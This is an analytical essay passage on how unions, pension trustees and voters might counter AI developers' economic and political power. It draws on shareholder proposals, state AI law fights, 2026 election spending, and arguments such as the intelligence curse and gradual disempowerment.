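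Who benefits also depends on timing. If investors expect automation to raise profits, share prices rise before the profits arrive, and the gain goes to whoever already owns the shares. A worker who joins the plan later contributes when shares are expensive, and one who never works for a union employer gets nothing. Meidner's plan would have partly addressed this by having unions outside each industry elect about half the board of that industry's fund, so public employees and staff of small firms would also have had a say.

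### What trustees may refuse

The federal pension law of 1974 requires trustees of private-sector plans to act solely in the interest of members and their families, to invest prudently and to spread the risk. State laws put similar duties on most public plans. A trustee may therefore turn down an AI fund because it charges too much, locks up the money too long or adds to an already large holding in technology. Turning it down only to protect jobs is much riskier, because the law protects members as future pensioners rather than as employees.

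Calvello tries to close this gap by treating lost contributions as a financial risk to the plan. In the miners' case, Judge Gesell rejected a similar argument for buying shares in electric companies to promote the use of union coal. Refusing an investment is easier to defend than making one to apply pressure, especially if the plan can earn as much elsewhere. But a trustee would struggle to show that one plan's refusal saved any contributions.

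The political climate has also turned against such choices. The Washington Examiner article reports that the Labor Department has overturned a rule on considering environmental, social and governance factors in investment decisions. It argues that pension money belongs to workers rather than unions, and that taxpayers have to make up the difference when public plans earn too little. Both points are fair objections to any refusal that costs money, but they do not apply when a trustee finds an equally good investment without the AI exposure.

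### Shareholder votes on AI

Trustees who keep their shares can still vote them. In 2024 index funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, filed proposals asking Apple, Disney and Netflix to report on their use of AI and publish any ethical guidelines. The supporting statement at Apple cited the risks of biased decisions and layoffs through automation, according to *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, ruled that Apple and Disney could not keep the proposals off the ballot on the grounds that they concerned ordinary business, CIO Dive reported.

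The proposal won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024). Both results are high for proposals that management opposed, and the union-linked funds could not have cast nearly that many votes themselves. But the proposals asked only for information, which many investors want for their own reasons, and would not have prevented any layoffs.

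By 2026 such proposals had become harder to win. Support for proposals on workforce matters averaged 6%, and their number had fallen by nearly 60% since 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). That category includes diversity and pay equity, so the 6% is only a rough guide to how a proposal on AI and jobs would do. In June, Walmart's shareholders rejected a request by United for Respect, an advocacy group, for a report on how AI affects the company's workers' jobs, pay and training, according to The American Bazaar.

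Fewer shareholder proposals now reach a vote. SEC staff largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals, and submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season*. Four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 reached the ballot, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*.

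The unions' priorities have changed too. In May, the AFL-CIO (2026) listed 17 shareholder proposals as its key votes for the year, and none concerned AI and jobs. The closest were requests for reports on data privacy at Home Depot and Lowe's and on human rights at Palantir.

An American joint benefit fund cannot vote its shares as a union would, because employers choose half the trustees and all trustees must vote in members' financial interest. If a proposal would save 1,000 jobs but lower the share price, a union would support it, while a trustee would have to justify the plan's loss. Swedish law gave local unions half the votes attached to the wage-earner funds' shares, but the funds held too few shares for those votes to matter. American plans own enough shares, but pension law limits how they can vote them.

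A proposal closer to Meidner's has appeared in the United States, though it did not come from the unions. Politicians on the left and right, including President Trump, have suggested that leading AI companies give the government shares, with the returns going to the public. According to Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said that Trump's similar schemes in other industries never seemed to materialise, and that unions cared more about how companies used the technology. Sweden's experience supports her doubts about relying on a government, since a later government can take the shares back. But rules on how companies use AI would not bring money into a pension fund whose members had already lost their jobs.

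## Unions as a political counterweight to AI developers

Pension fund trustees must put the fund's investments first when they vote its shares, but a union can openly use its own money and members to press for rules on AI. It could then act as a counterweight to AI developers, an organised group strong enough to limit what a powerful company or government can do.

According to one argument, automation threatens this role by reducing union membership. Members supply a union with money, votes and the power to strike, which give it influence over employers and politicians. A union with fewer members has less of all three. Companies and governments that need fewer workers then have less reason to listen to the workers who remain. Researchers have tested whether unions' resources give them influence in American elections, but the claim that companies and governments will listen less is mostly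 a forecast.

### Galbraith's countervailing power

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large American companies were no longer restrained much by competition between sellers, but by organised customers and suppliers, whose strength he called countervailing power. Large retail chains forced manufacturers to cut prices, and steelworkers built a strong union because they faced strong steel companies. Galbraith thought that a powerful company tends to provoke its own opposition, because its profits give workers something to organise for.

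Galbraith admitted that unions fail to check a company's power when demand is high, since the company can then grant a pay rise and charge its customers for it. The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful groups could just as well share the gains at everyone else's expense. The coal agreement of 1950 partly supports Stigler. The union accepted machines in return for royalties from the mine operators, and many of the miners who lost their jobs later lost their medical cover too.

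OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to make concessions to unions, since each is worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). But most people whose jobs their products change work for other employers. Supermarket staff, for example, can strike against Kroger but not against the company that sells Kroger its software.

Unions can still influence AI developers indirectly by limiting how employers use AI. The journalists' union, The NewsGuild-CWA (2025), told senators that more than three dozen of its contracts covered AI. Such clauses affect a developer's sales only if unions win them at many of its customers, and unions represent few workers in the professional and financial firms that buy a lot of software.

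### Governments that need workers less

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could weaken the social contract. Governments and companies now gain by investing in people, because people are both the producers and the consumers in the economy. If AI can do the producing, power could come to depend on land, capital, resources and control over AI, and powerful actors could lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people.

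Suppose a government collects $80 of every $100 in revenue from wages. If poor schools make workers 10% less productive and their pay falls to match, the government loses $8. If only $20 comes from wages and the rest from AI companies, the same fall in pay costs it $2. The government may still want good schools, but it has less financial reason to pay for them.

The resource curse is the idea that countries living on oil often serve their citizens badly. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares AI to oil to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. Saudi citizens have incomes but little say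 in how the country is run, and the state bans trade unions. The Saudi example therefore supports a narrower claim, that a government can pay people without having to listen to them.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, including the years before they produced oil, and found that dependence on oil did not generally lead to dictatorship. Many oil states were undemocratic before they found oil. Norway was a democracy with strong unions before it found oil, and it remained one. If AI works like oil, countries with strong institutions when the money arrives should do better, which is a reason to care about unions now.

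*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. People control their institutions partly through formal means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because the institutions cannot run without them. As AI replaces people in one area after another, they lose the control that comes from being needed, and the formal means may weaken too because those who profit from AI can spend their money on politics. Even if nobody seizes power, a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes becomes less responsive to them.

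*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in this and similar scenarios that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection is strong because developers need power stations, chip factories, customers and a working legal system, which a society with failing institutions may not provide. A breakdown might therefore stop AI development before people had lost all influence, though it would also be a bad outcome.

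### Right-to-work laws and elections

Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, tested whether weakening unions reduces their political influence. They studied right-to-work laws, which let workers avoid paying for a union contract, by comparing counties on either side of a state line from 1980 to 2016, where one state had such a law and its neighbour did not. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar economies, so a gap that opens after one state passes the law is more likely to be caused by the law.

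In one study, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 percentage points after a state passed a right-to-work law. The effects were similar in races for the Senate, the House and governorships, and turnout fell by 2 points. Unions gave less money to Democrats, and campaigns contacted fewer potential Democratic voters. Fewer working-class candidates served in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy became more conservative.

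Lower turnout can explain only part of the lost vote. In a county where 60,000 of 100,000 eligible voters vote and split evenly between the parties, the Democratic share falls from 50% to 48.3% if 2,000 Democrats stop voting, which is about half of the measured effect. The rest would have to come from people who changed their vote, or from new Republican voters whose votes offset a larger fall in Democratic turnout. Either way, unions seem to have influenced how people voted as well as whether they voted.

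One weakness of the design is that only a handful of states, including Oklahoma, Indiana and Michigan, adopted these laws in the period. Another is that the politicians who passed them often changed other laws too, including voting rules that might reduce turnout. The laws also reduced unions' income and membership at the same time, so the study does not show how much influence a union would keep if it lost members but replaced their dues.

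A right-to-work law leaves workers in their jobs, where the union can still talk to them, while automation removes them from the workplace, so the political loss from automation could be larger. But people who lose their jobs still vote, and another organisation might mobilise them.

### Wisconsin after 2011

Wisconsin's Act 10 curbed bargaining by public employees but spared most police officers and firefighters. In *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon*, Hertel-Fernandez argues that conservative advocacy groups deliberately promoted laws of this kind to weaken public-sector unions as political opponents.

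The unions fought back while they still had most of their members. Opponents of the law collected more than 900,000 signatures to force a recall election against Governor Scott Walker, which he won in June 2012 with 53% of the vote. He then signed a right-to-work law in 2015. The unions' membership was large and angry, but it could not reverse the law because a majority of voters was willing to accept it.

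Wisconsin's public-sector unions have lost much of their membership since Act 10, but the state's elections remain close. The presidential margin was under one percentage point in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and Democrats have won the governorship since the law passed. These results are consistent with the border-county study. If the laws had cost Democrats 3.5 points in Wisconsin, the party would have won the state in 2016 and 2024 without them. The results suggest that the loss of union members shifted the balance between the parties, while other forces kept it fairly even.

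### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the ban covered automated decision-making systems as well as AI, and the Senate's version made states' federal broadband funding depend on compliance. Under the Senate's version, a state that limited software for scheduling or dismissing workers could have lost that funding.

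On June 18 the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 national unions asked the Senate to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Teamsters, who are outside the federation, wrote on behalf of 1.3 million members, according to The Dallas Express. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then agreed to shorten the ban to five years. The AFL-CIO called this "dangerously worse than the original version", and the West Coast dockworkers' union, ILWU (2025), objected that it would still block every state from protecting workers.

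Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Union opposition was only part of the reason. Civil rights groups, state attorneys general and members of Congress from both parties also opposed the ban, and many of the 99 senators usually vote against unions. The unions' letters probably mattered most to Democrats, who were likely to oppose the bill anyway.

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. The AFL-CIO wrote to the House on behalf of nearly 15 million workers to oppose the ban, and Congress left it out of that bill too. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Unions could defend state laws in Congress by helping to block a bill, but an executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress.

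Winning new laws is harder than stopping a ban. After the Senate vote, an AFL-CIO task force planned model bills for other states to copy, based on proposals in states such as California and Massachusetts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In California, unions got the legislature to pass a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in October 2025. In December, New York enacted a law, supported by the actors' union, that requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers.

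New York's law requires a notice, while California's bill would have cost employers more by changing how companies manage staff in every industry. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they fit the view that unions win most easily where the cost to business is small.

By May 2026 the contest in Washington had shifted to what a federal AI law should contain. Forty organisations, including the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, asked Congress to put workers at the centre of the law, according to Economic Policy Institute News (2026).

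### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

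AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) counts $62.8 million for the two main networks in federal filings to November 11. The table lists these sums with other political spending, but its rows cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they give only a sense of scale.

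| Spender | What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI committees for lighter regulation | Spending on candidates, 2025–26 | $36.0 million |
| AI committees for stronger regulation | Spending on candidates, 2025–26 | $26.8 million |
| Technology companies' own PACs | Mostly gifts to campaigns, 2025–26 | $2.4 million |
| Cryptocurrency super PACs | Spending on the midterms | $170 million |
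| Corporations as a whole | Federal political spending on the midterms | $646 million |
| Union PACs | All spending, 2025 only | $138.6 million |
| Four public-sector unions and their state branches | Politics in a broad sense, 2023–24 | More than $915 million |

The cryptocurrency figure comes from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), and the corporate total from Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Union PACs, which are political funds that members support voluntarily, had $249 million at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). That is about two and a half times Leading the Future's original fund of around $100 million.

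The last row comes from a critic of unions, the Commonwealth Foundation. Its *The Battle for Worker Freedom* includes money from unions' general funds, which can go to sympathetic charities as well as election campaigns. This broad definition makes the total large, and the table has no comparable figure for corporations. But the foundation also supports the first steps of the counterweight argument by pointing out that unions can raise general funds, which come mostly from dues, far more easily than PAC money. A fall in dues would therefore reduce their most convenient source of political money.

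Union PACs also depend on members. They raised $214.6 million in 2025, or about $15 for each of the country's 14.7 million union members. If automation cut membership by a third and the remaining members each gave the same amount, the PACs would lose roughly $72 million a year, slightly less than AI super PACs spent over the whole election.

### What the money achieved

The AI money had little visible effect on who won. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, more than two fifths of it supporting or opposing one candidate. That candidate was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned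 on AI safety.

Both networks then largely avoided close races. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. Sledge's interviewees put this down to public anger over data centres and job losses. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

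Unions put people as well as money into the 2026 midterm campaign. In June the AFL-CIO planned to send 50,000 "election protectors" into the field, according to *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles* (Gruenberg, 2026). After the election it counted a record 639 union members elected to public office, according to Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026). Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for ‘Many vs. Mighty’ Midterms* (2026) lists union-backed winners in Senate races in Michigan, Maine and Ohio. Sherrod Brown won in Ohio although the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate.

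These results are weaker evidence of union power than the AFL-CIO's slogan of a "union-made" wave suggests, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and almost any group that supported them would have done well too. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) reports that all of the main Democratic Senate committee's general-election spending in called races backed winners, compared with 3% of its Republican counterpart's. The independent Dan Osborn, who had led a strike at Kellogg's, lost his Senate race in Nebraska by about six points after the cryptocurrency industry spent nearly $13.5 million against him.

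The unions also have other priorities. Their agenda for the new Congress starts with a higher minimum wage and the PRO Act, a bill that would make organising easier, according to *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (Gruenberg, 2026). This makes sense for a movement short of members, since the PRO Act would also let unions collect fees in right-to-work states. But a union has limited influence, and AI rules compete for it with wages, health care and labour law, while AI super PACs focus only on AI.

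### Objections to relying on unions

Unions can block technology that would benefit other people. The dockworkers' contract bans fully automated terminals until 2030, and if such terminals would move goods more cheaply, everyone who buys those goods pays for the ban. A hospital union might oppose software that improves diagnosis for the same reason it opposes software that only speeds up its members' work. The NewsGuild-CWA told senators that it does not oppose the use of AI, and in its contracts it tries to control the technology rather than exclude it. Still, union leaders answer to the members who elect them, and the patients or shoppers affected by their decisions cannot vote.

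Only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' agreement gave nothing to casual workers, and the miners' fund dropped men soon after they lost their jobs. Unions might bargain for their current members and leave young workers to compete with AI for the remaining work.

Unions help non-members more when they campaign for laws, because a legal limit on automated dismissals covers every worker in the state. *Unions look beyond their rolls to build a new movement* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some state labour groups are now trying to build support well beyond their members. It is too early to know whether people who pay no dues will stay involved between elections.

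Voters can also restrain AI developers, and they do not need jobs to do so. In November 2026 they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, a much clearer result than anything unions achieved on AI that year. But ballot measures are better suited to blocking a building than to writing rules for software, and many states do not allow such measures.

Courts can impose large costs on developers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, which authors did not need a union to bring. But courts apply existing law, and few laws forbid companies from replacing their staff. Courts are also slow. Federal unions lost most of their dues within weeks in 2025 and were still in court a year later.

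AI companies' own employees may have the most direct influence over them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The employees succeeded without a union because the company could not run without them. Strikes depend on the same power, which would weaken if AI took over the employees' work. The episode also shows that employees may use their power to support a company's leaders instead of restraining them.

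Competing companies can also be a check. The largest financial support for stricter rules in the Bores race came from Public First, a network that an AI developer had backed, which spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Such support lasts only as long as the company's interests and views favor stricter rules.

### Why new revenue does not replace the power to strike

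Payments on output, taxes on AI or income from shares could replace the dues and contributions that automation removes, but they would not replace the strike, whose power depends on what an employer loses when people stop working.

Suppose 1,000 warehouse workers can cost their employer $1 million a day by striking, and the union pays each of them $100 a day from a $10 million strike fund. The fund lasts 100 days. If machines replace 800 workers but the warehouse still cannot run without the other 200, a strike still costs the employer $1 million a day, and the fund lasts 500 days. The union's power to strike has grown even though its dues have fallen by 80%.

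If the software improves until the warehouse can do 95% of its work without the 200 workers, a strike costs the employer only $50,000 a day. Even with ten times as much money, the union would have little bargaining power. A union can therefore keep its strike power after losing many members, then lose it quickly when the remaining workers stop being essential.

About 24,000 container workers at East and Gulf coast ports can still stop trade worth more than $2.1 billion a day, or about $87,000 per worker. This helps explain how a workforce much smaller than in the 1950s won its 2024 pay rise with a three-day strike, and why the union fights so hard over who operates the cranes.

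Money in a benefit fund is even less useful in a dispute than money in a union's own account. The Central States fund holds $39 billion, almost 500 times what AI super PACs spent in the 2026 elections, but its trustees may not use it for strikes, organising or campaigns. A royalty or token tax paid into such a fund would protect pensions but would not strengthen the union.

People who no longer work can still vote, which is the best reply to the argument that people with an income but no job would be powerless. Retired miners and truck drivers could not threaten to strike, yet Congress rescued their pension plans in 2019 and 2021. The Senate passed the second rescue by 50 votes to 49. But unions with working members helped the retirees, who were asking for pensions they had already earned. Workers whom AI replaces at 30 would have no such claim.

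A union funded by the government would depend on the government it was supposed to restrain. Swedish governments showed the danger when they dissolved the wage-earner funds and later raised the cost of union-linked unemployment insurance. If the money came from a tax on AI use, the union would gain whenever companies bought more AI, including the AI that replaced its own members.
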